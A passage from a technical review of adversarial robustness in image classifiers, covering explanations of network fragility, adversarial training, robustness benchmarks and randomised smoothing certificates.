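The assumption of limited density fails because real photographs of pumpkins occupy far less than a ten-billionth of the cube. To estimate the volume each class occupies in their three datasets, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed all its images in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

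With such volumes, the bound is uninformative unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds λ/π. This is a typical change of about half the range from black to white at the smaller size and 96% of it at the larger. The attacks in the experiments needed mean squared changes of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

It is less certain that λ increases with image size than that it is well above zero. Each class had only a few hundred original photographs, which the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed to produce at least 30,000 samples. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so the samples barely outnumber the dimensions, and the box is probably too narrow in many directions. But the theorem is already uninformative at 32 by 32, where this problem is much smaller.

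This analysis relies on a theorem by Pal and colleagues, which shows that confinement to a tiny volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist. It is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody can yet check that for real photographs. The human example suggests that they are, so the explanation for fragility must include something networks do that people don't.

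### The images that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. People see cats only in a very special kind of image, but a network's perceptual manifold for cats may include vast numbers of images that look like noise.

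To sample this set, the researchers start from random noise and run a targeted gradient search, with no limit on how much the image can change, until the probability of the chosen class passes 90%. They use up to a million of these samples to estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

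(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate instead divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a d-dimensional set, the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), or about 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks it is only a lower bound.

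For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-28-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

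### How dimension could bring a class closer

They use a simple model to show why dimension should affect distance. The set of accepted images is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with n. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The ellipsoid can't reduce that distance at all, but it can reach towards the image in its own d directions.

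With n = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In simulations with radii chosen to match the estimated volume of a real network's set, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255. The model therefore shows distance shrinking as dimension grows, but it does not produce perturbations as small as real ones.

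### Eighteen networks and CLIP

Salvatore and colleagues derived two predictions: networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should be farther from a random starting image. They tested both on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Both trends were clear, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero as dimension rose. Similar trends appeared on ImageNet, in tests with nine classes and a threshold of 80%.

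Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In most cases the samples still looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog, and no sample was recognisable. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, people could recognise samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, which were deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140).

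The researchers also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They accepted images that scored at least 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description, and noise scores about 0.25. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000 out of 150,528. A string of random letters gave practically the same result. Excessive dimension therefore also occurs in networks that are not trained on a fixed list of classes, and it has little to do with what the text means.

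### What the dimension measurements can establish

The sampling method limits how much evidence the measured dimension provides beyond the distance. Each search starts from noise, which already varies in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, very close to the figures for the ordinary networks. The measurements are good evidence that these networks' confident regions come close to almost any noise image, but weaker evidence that high dimension is the cause, because a short distance by itself produces a high measured dimension.

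The fixed threshold of 90% also matters, because robust networks are less confident. It excludes most of the photographs that they classify correctly, but few of those that an ordinary network classifies correctly. Dividing a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would shrink the set of images that pass the threshold without changing any label or the network's robust accuracy. Some of the correlation across the 18 networks may therefore reflect the lower confidence of robust networks. CLIP's threshold of 0.6 likewise excludes typical photographs of the thing described.

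People also recognise a cat in a drawing or a grainy picture, so the set of images they accept is much larger than the set of photographs. Faint noise can even change a photograph of a cat slightly in all 3,072 directions without changing what people see. Comparing networks with photographs is therefore not quite the same as comparing them with people. The set people accept is surely much smaller than the network's, but 10 or 20 is not a measurement of the human set's dimension.

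In Tanay and Griffin's task with half-black and half-white images, each class region filled about half of the cube, yet the classifier was robust because the real images were far from the boundary. This is a counterexample to Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that networks can't be robust unless they accept sets of images with dimensions closer to those of the sets humans accept. Robustness depends on how close a wrong region comes to photographs, and the region's distance from noise indicates this only if the two distances are correlated. Salvatore and colleagues found a strong correlation across networks for the truck class. Searches that started from photographs of other classes ended slightly closer to their starting points than searches that started from noise.

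### Networks that use too little of the image

A network might also be fragile because it relies on only a small part of what distinguishes the classes. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; conference version at ICLR 2026) finds that a network can have as little as 1/√n of the robustness of the most robust classifier possible.

The basic example has n training points in n dimensions, each with its own label. Every coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. With n = 10,000, each point is about 100 from the origin, and the points are typically 141 apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training point therefore withstands any perturbation of a training point with an L2 norm up to nearly 70.

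Gao and colleagues assume that the network's output for each class is exactly 1 on that class's own training point and 0 on all the others. In a linear network, each output's weights must therefore be perpendicular to the other 9,999 training points, which leaves a single direction out of 10,000. A random point typically extends only about 1 unit in that direction, although its full length is 100. With a perturbation of a few units, however large n is, an attacker can remove this component and add a similar one for another class. The rest of the point still clearly identifies its original class, but the network doesn't use it.

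Both the nearest-point classifier and the network withstand random perturbations larger than adversarial ones by a factor of order √n. Since the nearest-point classifier is robust, explaining why noise is less effective than an attack is not enough to explain why networks are fragile.

However, this example depends mostly on Gao and colleagues' requirement that the wrong outputs be exactly 0. A correct answer requires only that the right output be the highest. The nearest training point xᵢ is the one with the highest value of x·xᵢ − ‖xᵢ‖²/2, which is also a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, so a linear network with these weights would be as robust as the nearest-point classifier. Gao and colleagues justify their requirement partly by its agreement with trained networks.

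Unlike the example, image datasets also have thousands of images per class, with structure that random points lack. Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to more layers, exponentially many points and some non-linear networks, and report a close match with experiments that include ImageNet networks. They also argue that the features Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust may be fragments of robust ones. The proofs show that compression can cause severe fragility, but not that it is the root cause in all networks.

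### Networks that have learned nothing yet

Adversarial perturbations can exist before a network is trained. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study two-class convolutional networks with random weights of the usual starting size. They prove that, for a given input, one gradient step changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. The step's L2 norm is below a constant that does not depend on n, the number of input values. A typical image's norm grows like √n, so the relative change shrinks like 1/√n, which is essentially the smallest possible for random weights.

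The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The network's output, whose sign decides the class, is at most some constant a in absolute value. Its gradient at the input has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by no more than C/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance, or at least 4a/3 in total. This is more than a, so the sign flips. A further argument shows that a single straight step also works.

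The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth non-linear function. The last condition excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had already covered random ReLU networks of any width, but its perturbations were larger and it did not show how to find them.

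Neither result covers trained networks. An untrained network has not learned to classify images, so the perturbations only change one arbitrary label to another. The theorems show that training starts from a fragile network, so ordinary training would have to remove this fragility even though no term in its loss penalises it.

### Results that separate the explanations

| Explanation | Why a wrong class is near | What would count against it |
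|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | Small wrong regions lie scattered around every image | One perturbation that works on most images |
| Concentration for every classifier | Each class is spread widely over the cube | Real classes confined to tiny volumes, or a robust classifier |
| Oversized confident regions | The network accepts far more images than people do | Networks that stay fragile after these regions shrink |
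| Feature compression | The network uses few of the differences between classes | Fragile networks whose gradients point along those differences |
| Random starting weights | Training leaves the original fragility in place | Fragility that is unrelated to the starting weights |

The evidence counts heavily against the first two explanations in the table, at least for photographs. The other three can all be partly right. A network that starts with random weights and learns to use only a few directions could easily end up accepting noise.

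Measuring perturbations at different image sizes does little to distinguish between concentration, feature compression and random weights, because all three imply an L2 norm that stays roughly constant as n grows. If so, the mean squared change per pixel value should fall by a factor of 39 when an image grows from 64 to 400 pixels per side. For the most robust networks in the experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, it fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and over 20 on synthetic pictures. It therefore fell as images grew, but by less than any of these simple models would imply.

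Changing one factor at a time is more informative. Enlarging digits by copying pixels leaves the task unchanged but makes ordinary networks less robust, so the data alone can't determine robustness. Ilyas and colleagues made networks considerably more robust by changing only the training images, so the starting weights and the network's design don't determine it on their own either.

Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis needs a similar intervention. Researchers could train a network to accept fewer noise images without showing it any adversarial perturbations. If oversized regions cause fragility, the network's robust accuracy should rise. If it stayed near zero, the correlation across the 18 networks would more likely be a side effect of how they became robust. To test feature compression, researchers could make a network use more of the differences between classes while keeping its clean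 accuracy the same, then measure whether the nearest boundary moves away.

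## Training against the worst-case perturbation

The loss in ordinary training has no term for altered images. Adversarial training adds one by placing the attacker's maximisation inside the defender's minimisation:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with the norm of δ at most ε and every value of xᵢ + δ between 0 and 1

Mądry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper made this the usual formulation, trace problems of the same form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. A loss below log 2 always means a correct answer, so if the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, the classifier labels the image correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented. However, this guarantee requires the true maximum, and for a deep network a gradient search finds only a lower bound on it.

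### One training step

In practice, the training program alternates between the two problems:

1. Draw a small random batch of training images.
2. Hold θ fixed and attack each image, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, keep their original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ.
4. Update θ, discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

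The network changes slightly with every update, so the program has to compute new perturbations each time. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of size 2/255 from a random start, within an L∞ limit of 8/255. They ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, since the image would get a new random start in the next pass.

The attack accounts for most of the computation. Ten attack steps have since become common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

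### The gradient at the worst perturbation

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, justifies this. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇_θ (max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The program can hold the attacker's perturbation fixed when it calculates the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the model's parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the attacker changes one pixel by δ, giving a loss of 2θδ − δ². At θ = 3, the loss is highest at δ = 3, where it equals 9. If θ rises to 3.01 and δ stays at 3, the loss is 9.06. Moving δ to the attacker's new best value, 3.01, raises the loss only to 9.0601, because the loss is nearly flat around its maximum.

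The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when several perturbations tie for the maximum, because a step against the gradient for one of them can raise the loss for another. Suppose two perturbations of an image give the same loss, but the gradients with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) for the first and (1, −1) for the second. Moving against the first gradient with a step size of 0.1 lowers the loss for the first perturbation by about 0.5 but raises it for the second by about 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

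Mądry and colleagues overlook this case in a corollary stating that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. Latorre and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2023, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), and proposed choosing the direction from several adversarial examples at once. Searches from 100,000 random starts ended at many separate maxima with almost the same loss, so near-ties are not rare, though exact ties may be.

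A poor approximation of the maximum can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker maximises max(x′, 0)² over x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is zero for every negative x′. An attack that starts there has no gradient to follow and stays where it is. The defender's gradient is also zero, so the parameters never change.

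Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum of the loss is still the true maximum within some smaller set of perturbations, so training makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to approximate maxima, but reports that the method works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

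### Logistic regression, where the maximum is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, nobody needs to search. The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the lead of the correct answer, y(w·x + b), by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. (This ignores the limits on pixel values.) Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε Σⱼ|wⱼ| − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form, although their printed version multiplies the penalty by y, which is correct only for the class with y = 1. They compare it with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of Σⱼ|wⱼ| to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the sum from the lead, so its effect fades once the lead is large.

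Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to 8 and ε is 0.25, so the attack lowers every lead by 2. For an image with a lead of 10, the loss rises from 0.00005 to 0.0003. For an image with a lead of 1, it rises from 0.31 to 1.31. L1 weight decay with a coefficient of 0.25 would add 2 to the loss in both cases.

The formula also determines which pixels the classifier can use. If the two classes are equally common and training starts with all weights at zero, a small weight on one pixel raises the average lead by half the difference between the class averages at that pixel, times the weight. The attack lowers the lead by ε times the weight. The weight therefore helps only if the class averages differ by more than 2ε. At ε = 0.25, the average 3 and the average 7 must differ at that pixel by more than half the range from white to black. Ordinary training would put some weight on pixels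 with much smaller differences, and an attacker can exploit all of those at once.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are better placed than linear classifiers to become robust, because a network with enough hidden units can stay nearly constant around each training image and still produce different outputs for different images. This does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

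### Why training against a single step failed

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their attack was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with the fast gradient sign method, which computes each perturbation in one step. They gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on its perturbed version, which they recomputed as the network changed. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a larger network, adversarial training also reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

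The 17.9% came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later tested CIFAR-10 networks against both one step and many:

| Training of the larger CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

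The network trained against one-step attacks classified images altered by those attacks more accurately than clean ones, but it was not robust to attacks that took repeated steps. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, computes each perturbation from the correct label and produces only a very restricted set of patterns. A network can learn to recognise these patterns and recover the label from them, an effect known as label leaking.

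Training against a one-step attack can also produce a network that defeats that attack without being robust. Training minimises the loss at the point the attack reaches, where the loss may be far below its true maximum. The loss at that point can fall because the network has become robust, or because its loss surface now bends so that the gradient at the original image points towards a harmless corner of the budget. A misleading gradient of this kind is why one step failed and two smaller steps succeeded in the earlier three-pixel example of projected gradient descent. With a small enough budget, the loss is close to linear, one-step and multi-step attacks find much the same perturbations, and one-step training can be adequate.

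### What training against many steps achieved

On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack.

The network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter copies the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel only to 0.3, so a threshold above that removes all tampering with the background. The network learned this through adversarial training. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image.

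Robustness also required a larger network than clean accuracy did. Mądry and colleagues started with very small MNIST networks and kept doubling their size. The smallest learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

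### Robust accuracy today

These methods are usually compared on RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on its CIFAR-10 benchmark. Late in 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best result of 65.87%. By 2023 the record had risen to 71%. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) call this rise impressive but still far from satisfactory in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

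Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% as the highest figure on the leaderboard. The network that achieved it has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, but was modified after training using a method introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). Before each non-linear function, the method replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average, which blocks small disturbances. This replacement makes the gradient zero near the average, so claims like this need testing with an attack designed for the defence as well as with AutoAttack.

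For ImageNet, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four high-performing robust models on 1,000 validation images. The best model, a transformer called Swin-L, had a robust accuracy of 62.3%. With so few images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
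|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255** | | |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Highest in Bunzel's survey, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| **ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255** | | |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
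| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel surveyed date from 2018 to 2024, so the record seems to have moved little in the last two years.

### What scale has bought, and where it may stop

Much of the improvement since 2020 came from larger networks and artificial training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues used generative models to produce new images of the ten classes and trained their best network on 300 million of them, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. A smaller network trained only on generated images still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

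They also found that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. Using the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters scored about one percentage point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million, because the smaller network trained on more images.

To estimate how far this can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted the loss under attack to a formula that simplifies, for perfect artificial images, to

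L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. (N and α have other meanings elsewhere.) The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains, and its fitted value corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed. 25,000 top-end processors would take 3,000 years to do this. Debenedetti and colleagues, who fitted their own curves, also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

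The formula predicted the results for two image generators left out of the fit, but that doesn't show that it holds when extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude. An independent reason for the predicted plateau would make it easier to believe, and Bartoldson and colleagues looked for one in the images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the team classified the altered versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

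Participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, and some of the images plainly depict the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Assuming people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

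The sample was only three people, all from the research team and so with a stake in the result. The close match may also be partly luck, since the perturbations targeted one network, while the plateau applies to networks that don't exist yet. But the finding matters because an adversarial example, by definition, must keep its correct label. At 8/255, attacks on ordinary networks usually meet that requirement. Attacks on very robust networks sometimes succeed only by changing what the picture shows, and counting those as errors understates the networks' robustness.

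### The loss of clean accuracy

The best robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary one. Part of this difference comes from the choice of architecture. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. At the usual L∞ budgets, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Some of the robust models were trained on extra data, so adversarial training alone may reduce accuracy by more.

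Researchers can choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy for a given network and dataset. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), raising a parameter that controls this balance lowered the clean accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks and raised their robust accuracy.

Some researchers argue that no method can avoid this cost, because the most accurate classifier has to use features that an attacker can manipulate. The two-coordinate example that illustrated Ilyas and colleagues' account of brittle features makes the argument exact. Its second coordinate separates the classes as well as the first does, but on a scale ten times smaller. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, the two best strategies score as follows:

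| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both coordinates in the most accurate way | 92% | 44% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 84% | 79% |

More data or a larger network would not help here, because any classifier with a clean accuracy of 92% can be fooled by an attacker more than half the time.

The example proves that the conflict can be inherent in a dataset, but not that it is inherent in photographs. People achieve both clean and robust accuracy, except on images whose content the attack changes. Networks have also improved on both. From Mądry and colleagues' network to Bartoldson and colleagues', robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 percentage points and clean accuracy by 6.5. If the conflict lay entirely in the data, and the early networks had been near its limit, neither could have improved without lowering the other. Much of the early loss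 of accuracy probably came from networks that were too small and had too few training images.

Bunzel finds that the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary models has narrowed over the years, but in the most recent year covered it was still more than 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, at 4.3 points.

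### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations it includes. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept its accuracy against perturbations up to the training budget of 0.3, but lost it abruptly when they were slightly larger. The thresholds the network learned may explain this, since a filter that blocks pixels raised to 0.3 may let through pixels raised to 0.4.

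Training against L∞ perturbations does not guarantee resistance to perturbations bounded in another norm. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half of its range, or about 127 steps, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 never allows a change of more than eight. Mądry and colleagues found that their L∞-trained MNIST network retained considerable resistance to L2 perturbations, but they measured this with gradient attacks, which can miss adversarial examples when a network thresholds its inputs.

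MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, is the broadest comparison, covering 16 models and nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that every model was less accurate than random guessing when it faced the worst of all these attacks. The test is severe because an image counts as correct only if every attack fails on it, but it reflects the situation of a defender who can't choose the attack.

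A network can also overfit to its training images, as Robey and colleagues' cross-entropy network did when further training lowered its robust accuracy. Researchers therefore often keep the saved version that did best under attack on images held out from training.

### Gradients that resemble objects

The input gradient of a robust network tends to follow the outlines and parts of the object, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise to a person. In the linear case, this happens because the input gradient for each image is a multiple of the weights, and adversarial training removes the weights from pixels where the classes differ only slightly. The remaining weights are on the pixels where a 3 and a 7 differ most, which a person would also look at. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same change in a deeper network, whose weights became more localised and easier to interpret after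 adversarial training.

The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study are further evidence, since an attack that mostly follows the gradient could produce a recognisable wrong object only if the gradient pointed towards one. The study also cites Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations with a small L2 norm fool people more easily when the perturbations come from a robust network. People may misjudge such images even with plenty of time to look.

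Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks see as people do, using images designed to make robust ImageNet networks disagree. They took two networks at a time and assigned each a different class, such as lion and race car. A search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each network gave its assigned class a high probability. Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each.

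Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to set it against another network, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because the two in a pair always give opposite answers, so whenever one agrees with a person the other disagrees. Their scores are therefore informative only as a comparison between networks, and none of the four did clearly better than the others.

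A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem because Reznik and colleagues did not use those models to make the images. The models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Robust networks therefore share some of the features that people use, but draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Salvatore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from unrecognisable images that even robust networks confidently assign to a class.

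### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that a particular image is safe. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, provides one for L2 perturbations. The system adds normally distributed noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half and the noise has a standard deviation σ, no perturbation can change it unless its L2 norm is at least

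σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. If the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "pelican" and σ is 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

The proof uses the same geometry that links errors on noisy images to nearby adversarial examples. Moving the image moves all its noisy copies with it, and errors increase fastest if the misclassified copies all lie behind a single flat boundary. Even in that worst case, the image has to move by 0.58 before half the copies are misclassified. The argument does not depend on the network's internal workings, so it applies to networks far too large for other kinds of proof.

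The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the network itself, and it requires the network to classify noisy images well. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program can only estimate p from a sample. Classifying one image may take thousands of runs of the network.

Guaranteeing a larger distance requires heavier noise. To cover every L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the guaranteed L2 distance would have to be 1.74. With σ = 0.25, that guarantee would hold only if fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred billion were misclassified, which no practical sample can confirm. With σ = 1, an error rate of 4% would be low enough, but the noise would typically change each pixel value by as much as the full range from black to white.
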